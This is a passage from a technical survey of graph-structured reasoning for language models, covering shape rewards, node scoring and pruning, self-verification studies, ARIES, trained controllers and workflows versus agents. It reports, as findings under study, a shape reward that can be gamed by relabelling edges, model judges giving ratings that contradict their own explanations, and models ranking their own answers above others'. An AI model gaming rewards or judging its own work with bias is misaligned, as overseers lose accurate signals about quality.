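| Format | The average of three checks on labels and parents | "Known" nodes with no parents, merges with at least two, refinements with exactly one |
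| Connectivity | 1/n for a graph in n disconnected pieces | One connected graph |
| Useful text | Tokens in nodes on a path from start to answer, divided by all tokens | Few and short dead ends |
| Reachability | 1 if a path leads from start to answer, otherwise 0 | An unbroken line of reasoning |
| Reverse search | Nodes with a path to the answer, divided by all nodes | Few dead ends |

The overall shape score is a weighted average of the five. The program can calculate it without judging what any node says, which keeps the compute needed for training low but has odd consequences. One printed training example solves the same number-base problem in 18 nodes. Node 17 checks the result, but the answer in node 18 doesn't list it as a parent, so the check is a dead end and the graph scores 17/18 for reverse search. The graph would have scored 1 if the model had left out the check, or if it had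 listed node 17 as a parent of the answer without changing any of the reasoning.

To keep the model from pursuing good shapes at the expense of right answers, Liu and colleagues limit what the shape score can do. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers. If r is the share of correct ones and s is an answer's shape score, training uses

A = (1 − r) + max(0, s − s̄) for a correct answer,

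A = −r + min(0, s − s̄) for a wrong answer,

where s̄ is the average shape score among the correct or wrong answers respectively. Training makes an answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. If half the answers are correct, a correct answer gets 0.5, or 0.7 if its shape score is 0.2 above average. A wrong answer gets −0.5, or −0.7 if its shape score is 0.2 below average. A good shape can never make up for a wrong answer.

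This restriction made a large difference on the AIME 2024 competition problems. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 40.0% after learning from the examples, and reinforcement learning raised its score to 46.7%. With a standard method in place of this formula, reinforcement learning lowered the score from 40.0% to 32.5%.

The evidence that graphs themselves help is more moderate. Training on the graph versions of the examples gave 40.0%, compared with 31.5% for ordinary text versions. The full method reached 46.7% and standard reinforcement learning 43.8%, a difference of less than one question on a test of 30. The clearest effect was on length. Without the connectivity and useful-text scores, the average solution was more than three times as long, and accuracy fell to 43.3%.

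In *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a graph of calculations, and a program carries them out to produce the answer. Training rewards a valid graph, a correct result, and overlap with a reference graph that GPT-4o wrote for the same problem, so the model gets a higher reward for steps that also appear in the reference.

Across four small models, these rewards improved accuracy on all five tests, compared with training on example graphs alone. Average accuracy rose from 47% to 59% on iGSM, a set of computer-generated word problems, but only from 14% to 19% on the MATH test. Models that reasoned in ordinary text after reinforcement learning scored 61% on MATH. Senatorov and colleagues suggest that those models may partly have remembered the problems, because their checks showed considerable overlap between MATH and the training data. Another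 possible explanation is that many MATH problems fit poorly into a graph of arithmetic steps. In one test, removing the reward for matching the reference graph changed accuracy from 43.9% to 44.0%, so rewarding the developer's preferred steps brought no measurable benefit on that task.

### The developer's share of control

Training moves some decisions from the person who sets up a run to the developer who trained the model. The developer doesn't choose the nodes for a given problem, but influences which structures the model tends to produce.

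| Decision | Adaptive Graph of Thoughts | Parallel-R1 | Graph Reasoning Paradigm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of step | Whoever wrote the program and prompts | Developer, through tagged examples | Developer, through seven labels |
| When to branch | Model, within the user's caps | Model, with a tendency that the rewards shaped | Model, with a tendency that the examples and rewards shaped |
| Edges | Model | Fork and merge, as the developer designed | Model, with rewards for merges and against dead ends |
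| Main way to change the structure | Edit the prompts or caps | Train again with different rewards | Train again with different rewards |

A similar division arises when the developer trains a component other than the language model. Riesen and von Niederhäusern use a trained controller, and *From Roots to Rewards* (2025) uses a trained policy that decides when to split a question, look something up or answer directly.

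Users who didn't train the model know less about these choices than they would about a program they can read. The rewards behind the 14% and 80% branching rates in Parallel-R1 don't appear in the prompt or in the model's replies. A user can still run the model on a sample of their own problems, count how often it branches and how many branches feed into the answer, and compare the accuracy of answers with and without branching. The results apply only to the version tested, since a developer can change the rewards for the next version while the user's prompts stay the same.

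## Scoring nodes and deciding which to keep

Scores determine which thoughts the later steps of the graph build on. If the model supplies them, it makes that choice even when the user has written every step in advance.

Scoring thoughts and deciding which to keep involves three choices: what counts as a good thought, who or what applies that criterion, and how many thoughts to keep.

| Task | Criterion | Judge | Number kept |
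|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, Graph of Thoughts | Few mistakes | Code | 1 |
| Game of 24, Tree of Thoughts | The remaining numbers can still make 24 | Model | 5 |
| Merging contracts, Graph of Thoughts | Little repetition, nothing lost | Model | 3 drafts, later 1 |

The user set the criterion and the number in all three cases, so only the judge differs in who controls it.

A judge can rate each thought separately or compare several. Yao and colleagues had the model rate positions one at a time in the Game of 24, but had it vote for the best plan in creative writing because coherence is hard to score. A vote always produces a winner, even if every candidate is poor, while separate ratings can reveal that none is good enough.

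### Code, tests, people and models

Code that counts sorting mistakes gives the same list the same score every time and needs no model calls. Scoring with code works only when the user can express the criterion as a calculation.

If the thoughts are programs, the user can run tests on them. Suppose the model writes several Python functions to sort a list, including `sorted(set(x))`. That one passes a test on 3, 1, 2, but it would turn 4, 1, 4 into 1, 4 because `set` removes repeats. Since a program that fails a correct test must be wrong, tests rarely remove a good program, but they can keep a bad one that happens to work on the inputs tried. The user also has to run the model's code somewhere it can't do damage.

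A person can score nodes by almost any criterion, but the work is slow. In the creative-writing experiment, some of the researchers compared 100 pairs of passages without knowing which method had produced which. They preferred the tree's passage in 41 pairs and the chain's in 21, and found the other 38 about equally coherent. They did this only once, after the runs had finished. A person who scored every draft in the contract-merging plan would have to read 20 contracts per run, which would take 100 minutes at five minutes each.

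When no formula exists for scoring a node, systems usually use a language model because it can apply almost any criterion in seconds. Some instead use a separately trained scorer, such as a process reward model, which rates each step of a solution. The reward model's developer sets the criterion through the training examples, so the user may not know exactly what a high score means.

### Scoring a merged contract

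Besta and colleagues present a run in which GPT-3.5 had to merge four overlapping non-disclosure agreements into one. The plan was to generate five drafts and keep the best three, then make five attempts to combine those three, keep the best text so far, and make ten attempts to improve it.

The model rated each draft three times on two scales. For redundancy, 10 meant no repetition and 0 meant that at least half the information was redundant. For retention, 10 meant that the draft had kept everything from the originals and 0 that it had kept nothing. If r and t are the average ratings for redundancy and retention, the score is their harmonic mean,

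2rt/(r + t).

The harmonic mean penalises a draft that does well on only one scale. A draft with ratings of 0 and 10 would score 0, while an ordinary average would give it 5.

The draft with the highest score in the first round consisted of the four agreements pasted one after another, almost word for word. The model rated it 5, 8 and 3 for redundancy and 10, 10 and 9 for retention. The averages are 5.33 and 9.67, so the score is

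2 × 5.33 × 9.67/(5.33 + 9.67) = 6.87.

Two of these ratings don't fit the facts. The 8 came with an explanation that listed many sections as repeated. The 9 came with an explanation that the draft had lost the amounts of the fines, although the draft contains all three.

The five drafts scored 6.60, 6.87, 6.60, 5.78 and 6.50, and the program kept the first three. If the model had given a 3 instead of the 8, to match its own explanation, the pasted draft's redundancy average would have been 3.67 and its score 5.32, the lowest of the five. The program would have kept the 6.50 draft instead. So if the other scores were right, one misjudged rating out of six removed a better draft. Even a one-point error can change the order, since with a 7 the pasted draft would have scored 6.59 and fallen from first to third.

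The error also affected the next step. The five attempts to combine drafts scored between 5.62 and 6.60, so none beat 6.87 and the program discarded them all. The final contract therefore descends from the pasted draft alone. The user had planned a merge of the best drafts, but because of the model's ratings, the merge had no effect on the result.

In the last round, the winner scored 7.78 and the runner-up 7.30. The winner received 8, 10 and 10 for retention, although it omits one of the fines, the duty to return or destroy confidential material, and the list of information that doesn't count as confidential. If all three ratings had been 8, its score would have been 7.27 and the runner-up would have won. The runner-up's ratings may have been just as unreliable.

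### How well GPT-4 checked its own answers

The contract has no single right answer, so errors in its scores are hard to measure. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, used puzzles whose solutions code can check exactly. GPT-4 generated a solution, then checked it in a separate prompt. If the check rejected the solution, the program sent the criticism back to GPT-4 and requested another solution, for up to 15 rounds.

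They compared this loop with a much simpler method, where the program sent the same question up to 15 times and an exact checker picked out any correct answer. The puzzles were the Game of 24, colouring a network so that linked points have different colours, and stacking blocks, both with the normal vocabulary and with it disguised.

| Task | Solved in one attempt | Solved with self-checking | Solved in 15 attempts with an exact checker | Correct solutions the model rejected |
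|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 28% | 21% |
| Colouring | 16% | 2% | 40% | 96% |
| Blocks | 40% | 55% | 68% | 15% |
| Disguised blocks | 4% | 0% | 9% | 97% |

Self-checking made the results worse on three of the four tasks, mainly because the model rejected correct solutions and replaced them with wrong ones. Detailed feedback from the exact checker led to a higher success rate than 15 repeated attempts on the ordinary blocks task (87%) and the Game of 24 (38%), but not on the other two tasks.

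When asked to check step by step, GPT-4 judged 98.8% of expressions in the Game of 24 correctly, up from 87%. The full loop then solved 32% of the games, close to the 38% it solved with detailed feedback from an exact checker. The longer checks used 17 times as many output tokens and more than doubled the cost of checking. Checking step by step made little difference to the loop's results on the other tasks, and in colouring the model still rejected 60% of correct solutions.

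Stechly and colleagues also tested whether a tree search needs the model's ratings. Tree of Thoughts had solved 74% of the harder games, using what they estimated was as much compute as about 150 chain-of-thought attempts. They made 150 direct attempts at each of the same games, used code to pick out a correct answer, and solved 70%. Direct answers omit the intermediate steps, so these attempts probably used less compute than the tree search.

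This result fits poorly with the earlier one, because Yao and colleagues solved only 33% of the same games with 100 direct attempts each. The prompts or the versions of GPT-4 probably differed. Still, where code can check the final answer, plain repetition is worth trying before a search in which the model rates every step. Stechly and colleagues expect a tree's remaining advantage to come from asking the model for easier, intermediate steps and leaving the search to a conventional algorithm.

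### Judging by newer models

Later models judge much harder material but still make enough errors to matter. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models judged olympiad-level proofs that human experts had already graded. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, so guessing would score 50%. Averaged over three prompts, the models scored between 76.6% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 87.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro).

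The criterion's wording mattered more than the choice of model. A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step grading lowered GPT-5.2's score by as much as 27.3 percentage points, mainly because it led the model to reject correct proofs. When models accepted flawed proofs, they had often repeated the faulty argument or filled in the missing part themselves. In a graph, that would let a gap in one thought carry over into every thought built on it.

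Naik and colleagues reduced the errors by calling the model 12 times with eight different prompts and accepting a proof only if at least eight of the verdicts were favourable. On one set of proofs, Qwen3.5-35B's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 85.2%, and the share of proofs on which it gave the same verdict three times in a row rose from 76.8% to 92.0%. Scoring thoughts this way takes 12 calls per thought.

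These models were judging proofs that other models had written. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) measured how models rank their own work. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising physicians, and each then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written them. Every model placed its own answer higher than the other seven judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for Sol. Removing the grading criteria or revealing which model wrote each answer changed the average very little. The study compared each model's rankings with those of other models because the physicians' review of the answers was still incomplete.

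Self-preference matters less in a typical graph than these figures suggest, because one model usually writes all the candidates. It can distort the choice if several models contribute drafts, or if the graph compares a model's text with a person's. It also affects fixed score cut-offs. On a scale of 0 to 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored its own answers 0.67 points higher than the other judges did, while GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own 0.75 points lower. A cut-off of 4 would therefore be lenient when Gemini scores its own answers and strict when GPT-5.6 Terra scores its own.

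A preference for longer answers can distort the choice even among drafts from one model. Ansari and colleagues found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, after accounting for which model wrote it. Some of that advantage may be deserved, since longer answers can be more complete.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models judge their own solutions much more accurately after explicit training in verification. The weakness in self-checking has therefore shrunk, but it persists on hard problems, and none of these studies repeats Stechly and colleagues' full loop with a newer model.

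An accurate judge can also fail when its input is wrong. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a checker that passed all 42 of its own test cases but failed in use because the model under test had given it the wrong sub-problems. Similarly, if a model loses a 4 while splitting a list to be sorted, code that compares each piece before and after sorting will find no mistakes. To catch the loss, the user has to compare at least one later thought with the original list.

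### Keep-the-best and score cut-offs

Keep-the-best retains a fixed number of thoughts, regardless of quality. A cut-off retains every thought above a certain score, which may be all of them or none. Keep-the-best makes the number of calls easier to predict, while a cut-off avoids using calls on a level where every candidate is poor.

In Yao and colleagues' crossword search, the model judged after each new word whether every remaining clue still had a possible answer. If it judged any clue impossible, the program abandoned the branch and backtracked. The model sometimes rejected boards that were already correct because it didn't recognise a rare word, such as "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum".

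Turning pruning off reduced the share of correct words from 60% to 41.5% in the tests. But the search without pruning reached the full solution in four of the 20 games, including three that the search with pruning had not solved within its 100 steps. The program identified and returned only one of these four solutions. Pruning saved enough steps to be worthwhile, but it left some puzzles unsolved that the model could have solved.

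Trained scorers make the same kind of error. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, studied searches in which a scorer kept eight of 64 partial solutions at each step. They counted a partial solution as usable if the model reached a right answer in any of several attempts to complete it. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the scorer had at some step cut every usable partial solution. These percentages may be somewhat too high, since a flawed partial solution can lead to the right answer by luck.

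When each method produced only one finished solution per problem, these searches beat repeated unscored attempts, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. The searches did worse with 32 solutions per problem, by about 5 points in one test on school mathematics and about 20 in one on competition problems. These results count a problem as solved if at least one answer was right, so a user would still need a way to recognise the right answer. Unscored attempts also can't all be ended by an early misjudgement.

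### Why a good branch gets lost

With more candidates, a bad one is more likely to receive an undeservedly high score. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses this effect by treating each score as the thought's true value plus a bias and a random error.

Suppose one candidate is good and the rest are bad, the good one's true value is 1 point higher, and each score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point. A single bad candidate would outscore the good one only 24% of the time, but with nine bad candidates, at least one would outscore it about 66% of the time. A program that keeps only the highest-scoring candidate would then lose the good branch.

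Keeping three of the ten candidates reduces the loss to about 35%, because three bad candidates would have to outscore the good one at once. This assumes the errors are independent. Three nearly identical thoughts are likely to receive similar scores, so the same misjudgement could put all three ahead. Joo and Klabjan therefore select a group of thoughts that score highly but differ from one another. This improved searches guided by a process reward model by 17% to 35% on average, without extra training.

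### Removing repeated checks

Some pruning rules use a thought's position in the graph instead of a score. *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) applies such a rule to models' written reasoning, which often contains checks of trivial steps or repeated checks of the same result.

The program first splits the text at words such as "wait". A second language model then turns the pieces into a graph and labels each node as progress, which moves the solution forward, or review, which checks or restates earlier work. The program removes a review node if either of these holds:

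- fewer than two later nodes can be reached from it;
- its depth is more than 90% of the graph's maximum depth.

In a graph 20 steps deep, the rule would keep a check at step 10 with five nodes after it but remove any check at step 19. A check just before the answer is among the first nodes removed, because only the answer follows it. Whether a check found a mistake does not affect whether it is kept.

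The pruning is applied to the training examples, not while the model is solving a user's problem. The model learns from the shortened texts, then goes through two further rounds of training that favour short, correct solutions. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the average length across five mathematics tests fell from 8,134 tokens to 4,660, and accuracy rose from 59.7% to 61.0%. The drop in length comes from the whole procedure, including a direct penalty on length, so it doesn't show the effect of the pruning rule alone.

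A 1.5-billion-parameter version improved in average accuracy, but its score on the AIME 2024 competition fell from 30.8% to 26.7%. A user of either model can't restore the missing checks by changing a setting in the graph, because the developer removed the checking behavior during training.

### Guarding against a wrong cut

The simplest protection is to keep more thoughts. In the earlier example with five candidates per thought and four levels, keeping three per level required generating 50 thoughts, compared with 20 if only one were kept. The benefit of the extra thoughts depends on how often the scorer is wrong. In the searches that Yu and colleagues examined, keeping more branches narrowed the gap to a perfect scorer, but a significant gap remained even with 16 branches.

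A user can also improve the scores, for example by combining ratings from several scorers, as *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (2025) proposes. Each additional scorer adds a rating for every thought. Averaging the ratings reduces random errors but doesn't correct mistakes that all the scorers share.

The program can save the thoughts it drops, which uses only disk space until one is needed. If the final answer fails an exact check, the program can reopen the highest-scoring thought it dropped. In the four-level example with one thought kept per level, reopening a candidate from the first level would take up to 15 more thoughts. The user needs some sign that the answer is wrong, so this works best when the final answer can be checked reliably but the intermediate thoughts can't.

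Where no such check exists, a person can re-score a random sample of the dropped thoughts. Re-scoring 50 thoughts at three minutes each would take two and a half hours. If three of the 50 should have been kept, the estimated rate of wrong cuts is 6%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. If the person finds no wrong cuts, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. A sample from just below the cut-off will usually turn up more mistakes for the same effort, but it can't be used to estimate the overall rate.

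## Choosing between a fixed sequence of operations and one chosen during the run

Scores can determine which operation comes next as well as which thoughts are kept. In a fixed graph, the program discards a thought with a poor score and moves on to the next step the user planned. If a model or a trained network chooses the operations during the run, it can respond to the same score by repairing the thought, splitting the problem further or stopping. Researchers have rarely compared the two approaches on the same tasks with the same model. *ARIES* (Gimenes, Cao and colleagues, 2025) includes such a comparison, in which the model's choices worked well on small problems and badly on larger ones.

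### A model that picks the next operation

ARIES divides the work between two language models. The policy agent picks operations, and the reasoning agent carries them out. The user writes the list of operations: split a problem, solve a piece, refine a faulty solution, drop thoughts, and merge solutions. Each round has four steps:

1. The program describes the situation to the policy agent in text, including the thoughts and edges so far, the operations already tried, and what each available operation requires and does.
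2. The policy agent writes an analysis of whether the current strategy is working, outlines some options, and names an operation and the thoughts to apply it to.
3. The program collects five such proposals and takes the most common one.
4. The reasoning agent carries out the operation and updates the graph.

The rounds continue until the system finds a solution or reaches a limit that the user sets.

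In one example, the task was to write a Python function that finds the shortest palindrome beginning with a given string. The policy agent first chose to split the problem, and the reasoning agent wrote an outline that relied on smaller, unwritten functions. The policy agent then had the reasoning agent write those functions. One of them failed its tests, so the policy agent chose to refine it. A fixed plan could contain the same steps, but its author would have to decide in advance how many repairs to attempt.

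The program takes votes because the policy agent often made different choices when given the same prompt again. In a sorting test with a 70-billion-parameter model, errors fell as the number of votes rose to five, and further votes added little. Without the written analysis, errors were higher and extra votes sometimes increased them.

### Results on programming problems

The fixed schedules in the comparison all follow one pattern. The program splits the problem, solves each piece, merges the solutions, and may then keep the best merge and refine it. An automatic search chose whether to include the last two steps and whether to make 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 attempts at solving, merging and refining. It looked for the settings that minimised

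αℰ + (1 − α)|Φ|,

where ℰ is the error, |Φ| is the number of operations, and α is a weight that gives the two terms about equal importance. The search therefore favoured cheap schedules as well as accurate ones.

Gimenes and colleagues saved the best settings after a quarter of the search, halfway through, and at the end. They then tested all the methods with Llama-3.1-405B on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. In ARIES, the same model filled both roles.

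| Method | Problems solved | Calls spent on tuning | Reported calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 77.4% | 0 | 1 |
| Fixed, quarter of the search | 66.3% | 1,160 | 34.8 |
| Fixed, half of the search | 67.5% | 2,368 | 24.3 |
| Fixed, full search | 60.1% | 4,742 | 8.17 |
| ARIES | 89.0% | 0 | 5.3 |

The paper's headline gain of 29 points compares ARIES with the fixed schedule that used the least computation and was the least accurate. ARIES beat the most accurate fixed schedule by 21.5 points and direct prompting, which uses a single prompt and no graph, by 11.6. Direct prompting also beat all three fixed schedules, so much of the 29-point gain reflects how poorly the split-and-merge pattern suited these problems. Splitting a function of a few lines into smaller functions that then have to fit together probably helps little.

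Even the 11.6 points may overstate the value of choosing operations. ARIES could run tests and send failures back to the model for repair, while direct prompting got one attempt and no feedback. A fairer baseline would have repeated the direct prompt until a program passed the tests.

The reported call counts also leave out the votes. A problem that took one round would need five votes and at least one call to do the work, which is already more than the reported average of 5.3 calls. Adding the votes for a single round raises that average to 10.3, above the 8.17 of the fixed schedule with the fewest calls, so the paper's claimed 35% reduction disappears. If every counted call had its own round of votes, the total would be about 32, close to the fixed schedule with the most calls. The votes are also long calls, since each includes a description of the whole graph and a written analysis.

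### Results on longer lists

The same model also sorted lists of digits and found the numbers common to two sets. The table gives the average number of mistakes. For sorting, it uses the formula from the original Graph of Thoughts experiments. For sets, each missing or extra number counts as one mistake.

| Task | Direct prompting | Best of the three fixed schedules | Fixed, full search | ARIES |
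|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting 32 | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Sorting 64 | 5.07 | 2.22 | 3.46 | 9.15 |
| Sorting 128 | 12.75 | 12.65 | 18.65 | 32.74 |
| Sets of 32 | – | 0.0 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Sets of 64 | – | 0.64 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| Sets of 128 | – | 0 | 2.54 | 4.62 |

ARIES made slightly fewer mistakes than the fixed schedules when sorting 32 numbers, but about four times as many as the best fixed schedule when sorting 64. It also did worse than a single direct prompt when sorting 64 or 128 numbers. The best fixed schedule beat it on all three set tasks. Picking the best of three schedules after seeing the results favors the fixed approach, but the fully searched schedule also beat ARIES on every task with more than 32 elements.

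Gimenes and colleagues present the set results as a success because they include the tuning calls in the cost. With 32 numbers, ARIES made less than half as many mistakes as the schedule produced by a quarter of the search, at less than a hundredth of the total cost. This comparison appears to count all the tuning toward a single problem, so the cost advantage would shrink as the user solved more problems with the same schedule.

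Merge operations accounted for most of the policy agent's errors on longer lists, with 86% at 64 numbers and 68% at 128. A list split into more pieces needs more merges, and the agent has to request each one at the right time and name the right thoughts. Even a controller that makes the right choice 95% of the time gets through 20 decisions without a mistake in only 36% of runs, compared with 81% for four decisions. It can recover from some mistakes, but a program that always merges the first list with the second never merges at the wrong time or picks the wrong lists.

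ARIES fared worse with a weaker model, losing to all three fixed schedules on all six tasks when Llama-3.1-70B filled both roles. It averaged 1.29 mistakes when sorting 32 numbers, compared with 0.73 to 0.95 for the fixed schedules and 2.2 for direct prompting. The fixed schedules used the same model to solve the pieces, so the problem was mainly the model's choice of operations. Gimenes and colleagues conclude that a policy agent needs enough parameters, but both models date from 2024 and many smaller models have since become better at planning, so a user has to test the particular model.

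### The price of tuning a schedule

The search for a HumanEval schedule took between 1,160 and 4,742 calls, and still produced nothing better than direct prompting. For sorting, the cost rose with the length of the list:

| List length | Quarter of the search | Full search |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 825 calls | 3,300 calls |
| 64 | 1,671 calls | 6,687 calls |
| 128 | 2,444 calls | 9,776 calls |

Gimenes and colleagues ran a separate search for each list length and each model, so a user who changed either would have to repeat it. But the search's calls are spread over every list sorted afterward. For lists of 64 numbers, its 1,671 calls add about 17 per list over 100 lists and 0.17 over 10,000, and the average number of mistakes falls from 9.15 to 2.22.

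Continuing the search didn't reliably reduce mistakes. On problems with 64 numbers, the full search took four times as many calls as its first quarter, and the average number of mistakes rose from 2.22 to 3.46. This can happen because the search also optimised for fewer operations. A user who cares mostly about accuracy could give the error more weight, or set a maximum number of calls per problem and minimise only the error.

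A user can also pick the plan's numbers by hand, as Besta and colleagues did for the original sorting plans. Automatic tuning barely improved on their plan for sorting 128 numbers, so choosing by hand can work well when the user understands the task.

Letting a model choose the steps doesn't remove the need for tuning. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026) compares hand-built workflows with ReAct, a loop in which the model chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one. Both had the same tools. The loop needed extra computation to work out the steps for each problem, which the paper calls an "agentic tax". Developers can reduce the loop's errors by hand, but this can also be slow and expensive. The fixed workflows took work too, since the researchers had tried different tools, loops and prompts on validation data.

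### A small network as the controller

A separately trained controller can make each choice with very little computation. In Riesen and von Niederhäusern's system, a small network builds the plan layer by layer from the user's operations. For example, it might add up a long list by splitting it, summing each half, merging the two results into a short list, and summing that list.

The network has two hidden layers of 64 units and doesn't read any of the thoughts. Its input consists of a few facts about the run:

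- the size of the original problem and of the current pieces;
- the depth and breadth of the plan so far;
- the operations in the plan and the network's previous actions;
- whether the last scored operation succeeded.

A plan can have at most 8 layers, 8 operations side by side and 32 operations in total, and the network can take at most 20 steps. In training, the network received a reward of 100 for a correct final result and a penalty of at least 20 for a wrong one. It also received a small reward for removing a layer that had just failed and a penalty for removing one that hadn't.

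Training took about 262,000 steps for each task, so Riesen and von Niederhäusern simulated the language model to avoid a very large number of calls. They had GPT-3.5 attempt an operation 100 times at each problem size and recorded how often it succeeded. In training, they replaced the call with a random draw that had the same probability of success. If the model had summed ten numbers correctly in 80 of 100 attempts, the simulated operation succeeded 80% of the time.

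Across five tasks, the trained networks solved 94% of problems at the sizes used in training and 75% across all sizes tested. The 75% includes the training sizes, so the rate on larger problems must be lower. The networks used more operations as problems grew, even beyond the training sizes, and solved clearly more problems than direct prompting did. Some results varied considerably between training runs with different random starting points.

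These figures come from the simulator, not from runs of a real language model. The simulator treats every attempt as independent, while a real model may make the same mistake each time it sees the same list. Several tasks include an operation that copies a thought five times so that the model can make five attempts at it. If one attempt succeeds half the time, five independent attempts include at least one success 97% of the time. Five attempts that tend to fail together would help much less, so the simulator probably makes this operation look more useful than it is.

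Riesen and von Niederhäusern compared the networks only with direct prompting, so their results don't show whether a trained controller beats a fixed plan. They could have tested this in the same simulator with little computation. Adding up a list involves three operations and at most eight layers, which allows only 9,840 sequences. They could have tried every sequence at each problem size to find the best fixed plan. To beat that plan, the network would have to respond to failures during the run.

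To reduce the user's work, *Auto Graph of Thoughts* (Ha, Ho and colleagues, 2024) instead has the language model write the prompts for each type of thought. Riesen and von Niederhäusern object that this approach depends on the language model's own ability to reason about the graph, whereas their trained network does not.

### Do outside graphs still help reasoning models?

A model that already explores and corrects its own work may not need either kind of graph. The survey *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning taught models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 to branch and correct themselves within a single reply, "eliminating the need for any external scaffold". A scaffold, or harness, is a program that calls a model repeatedly and keeps track of the results.

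Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, tested whether a model can learn to do without a scaffold. Their scaffold follows a fixed sequence. The model writes several independent solutions to a mathematics problem, then writes a new solution from each small group of them, and repeats the grouping step until one solution remains. The largest version started with 64 solutions and reduced them to 16, 4 and 1, using 85 calls in total.

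Qwen3-1.7B, with its reasoning mode turned off, solved about 31% of competition problems in one attempt and 43.6% with the 85-call scaffold. Gai and colleagues then trained it on transcripts of successful scaffold runs so that it would write the whole process in one reply. Its accuracy levelled off at around 36%. Training more of its parameters made little difference, but a 4-billion-parameter model trained the same way did better than the scaffold. Part of that improvement may come from the larger model's greater mathematical ability.

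The scaffold was also tested on QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning to write olympiad proofs. No version with seven or fewer calls produced a clear gain, but a 40-call version that started with 27 solutions did. Reinforcement learning therefore made small graphs much less useful for this model but didn't eliminate the benefit of a large one. The 300 test problems came from the model's training set, which may have left the scaffold less to improve.

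Gai and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why a simple program can add so much. Suppose the task is to determine whether a route exists between two given points, from the first to the second, in a network of N points with one-way links. A program can run the search and query the model at most N² times about whether a particular link exists, and the model only has to look up one table entry for each query. Without the program, the model has to work out the answer from the whole table. Under a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory (NL ⊈ TC⁰), no model with a fixed number of layers can do this for every network if its reasoning is limited to about log n tokens, where n is the length of the input.

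That limit is very tight, since the logarithm of a million is about 20. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens, so the theorem doesn't rule out that they can do the search themselves. An experiment with arithmetic expressions that took 20 steps to simplify supports this. A model that had learned to write out only some of the steps did much worse alone than with a scaffold that checked each step. Once it could write out 19 or 20 of the steps, it did as well alone as with the scaffold.

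Reasoning models can therefore do the work of an outside graph if they have learned the whole process and it fits in one reply. Liu, Hao and colleagues' results with Qwen3-30B also suggest this, since a model-generated graph added little to a long chain on most of their tests. But neither group compared a fixed graph with operations chosen by the model, and both used models far smaller than the strongest now available.

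### Workflows and agents

Software companies face the same choice when they build products, and they usually call the two options workflows and agents. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* defines a workflow as a system in which code sets the path between model calls, and an agent as one in which the model directs its own process. By these definitions, the sorting plan in Graph of Thoughts is a workflow. ARIES is closer to an agent, but it can use only the operations on the user's list.

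Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks because they are predictable, and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can foresee the number of steps. It warns that agents cost more and that their errors can compound. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends agents for work that involves judgement, unwieldy sets of rules or a lot of unstructured text. For other work, it suggests that "a deterministic solution may suffice". Both companies advise starting with something simple, even though they would earn more from the model usage of complicated systems. The advice comes from their experience with customers, and neither guide includes a controlled comparison.

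*A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026) describes assigning goods to customs categories, a task that suits a fixed workflow because its stages are stable and known in advance. The paper cites practitioners who argue that, for such tasks, a fixed sequence gives less variable results, easier debugging and tighter control of costs.

Fixed sequences have also worked in programming, though it looks less regular. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) cites Agentless, an early bug-fixing system that always located the fault, wrote a repair and validated it, in that order. It did better than systems that planned their own steps. Models have become much better since then, and Anthropic now lists coding among the best uses for agents because they can run tests and respond to the results.

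*Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes a team that moved from a fixed sequence to one chosen during the run. The team's research agent reads papers and proposes improvements to recommender systems, the software that chooses what to show each user. At first, engineers wrote the sequence of reading, checking and repair. They often had to add a branch for new papers and new business requirements, so they let the agent choose what to read and what to revise.

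This solved one problem but created others. The agent could keep reading without ever making a proposal, or reopen a broad investigation in response to a small review comment. The team therefore restored part of the fixed order by requiring the agent to submit a complete proposal first, and then deal only with whatever is preventing its approval. The surrounding program kept control of permissions, budgets and output checks throughout.

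### A plan the model writes before the run

The model can also write the whole plan just before the run and have a program carry it out. Anthropic added this option, called dynamic workflows, to its programming tool Claude Code in 2026. The user describes a task, and the model writes a script that starts subagents, passes results between them and combines their work. Anthropic's documentation frames the choice as "who holds the plan". In a dynamic workflow the plan is in the script, whereas with ordinary subagents the model decides what to do next at every turn.

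Depending on the permission settings, the user can see the planned phases before the run, read or edit the script, and refuse to start it. The user can also save a script that worked and run it again on new material, which makes it a fixed graph written by a model. The tool prevents the script from using the clock or random numbers so that a restarted run repeats the same calls. A script can still contain a loop such as "continue until a search finds nothing new", so a user who has read it may not know how many calls it will make.

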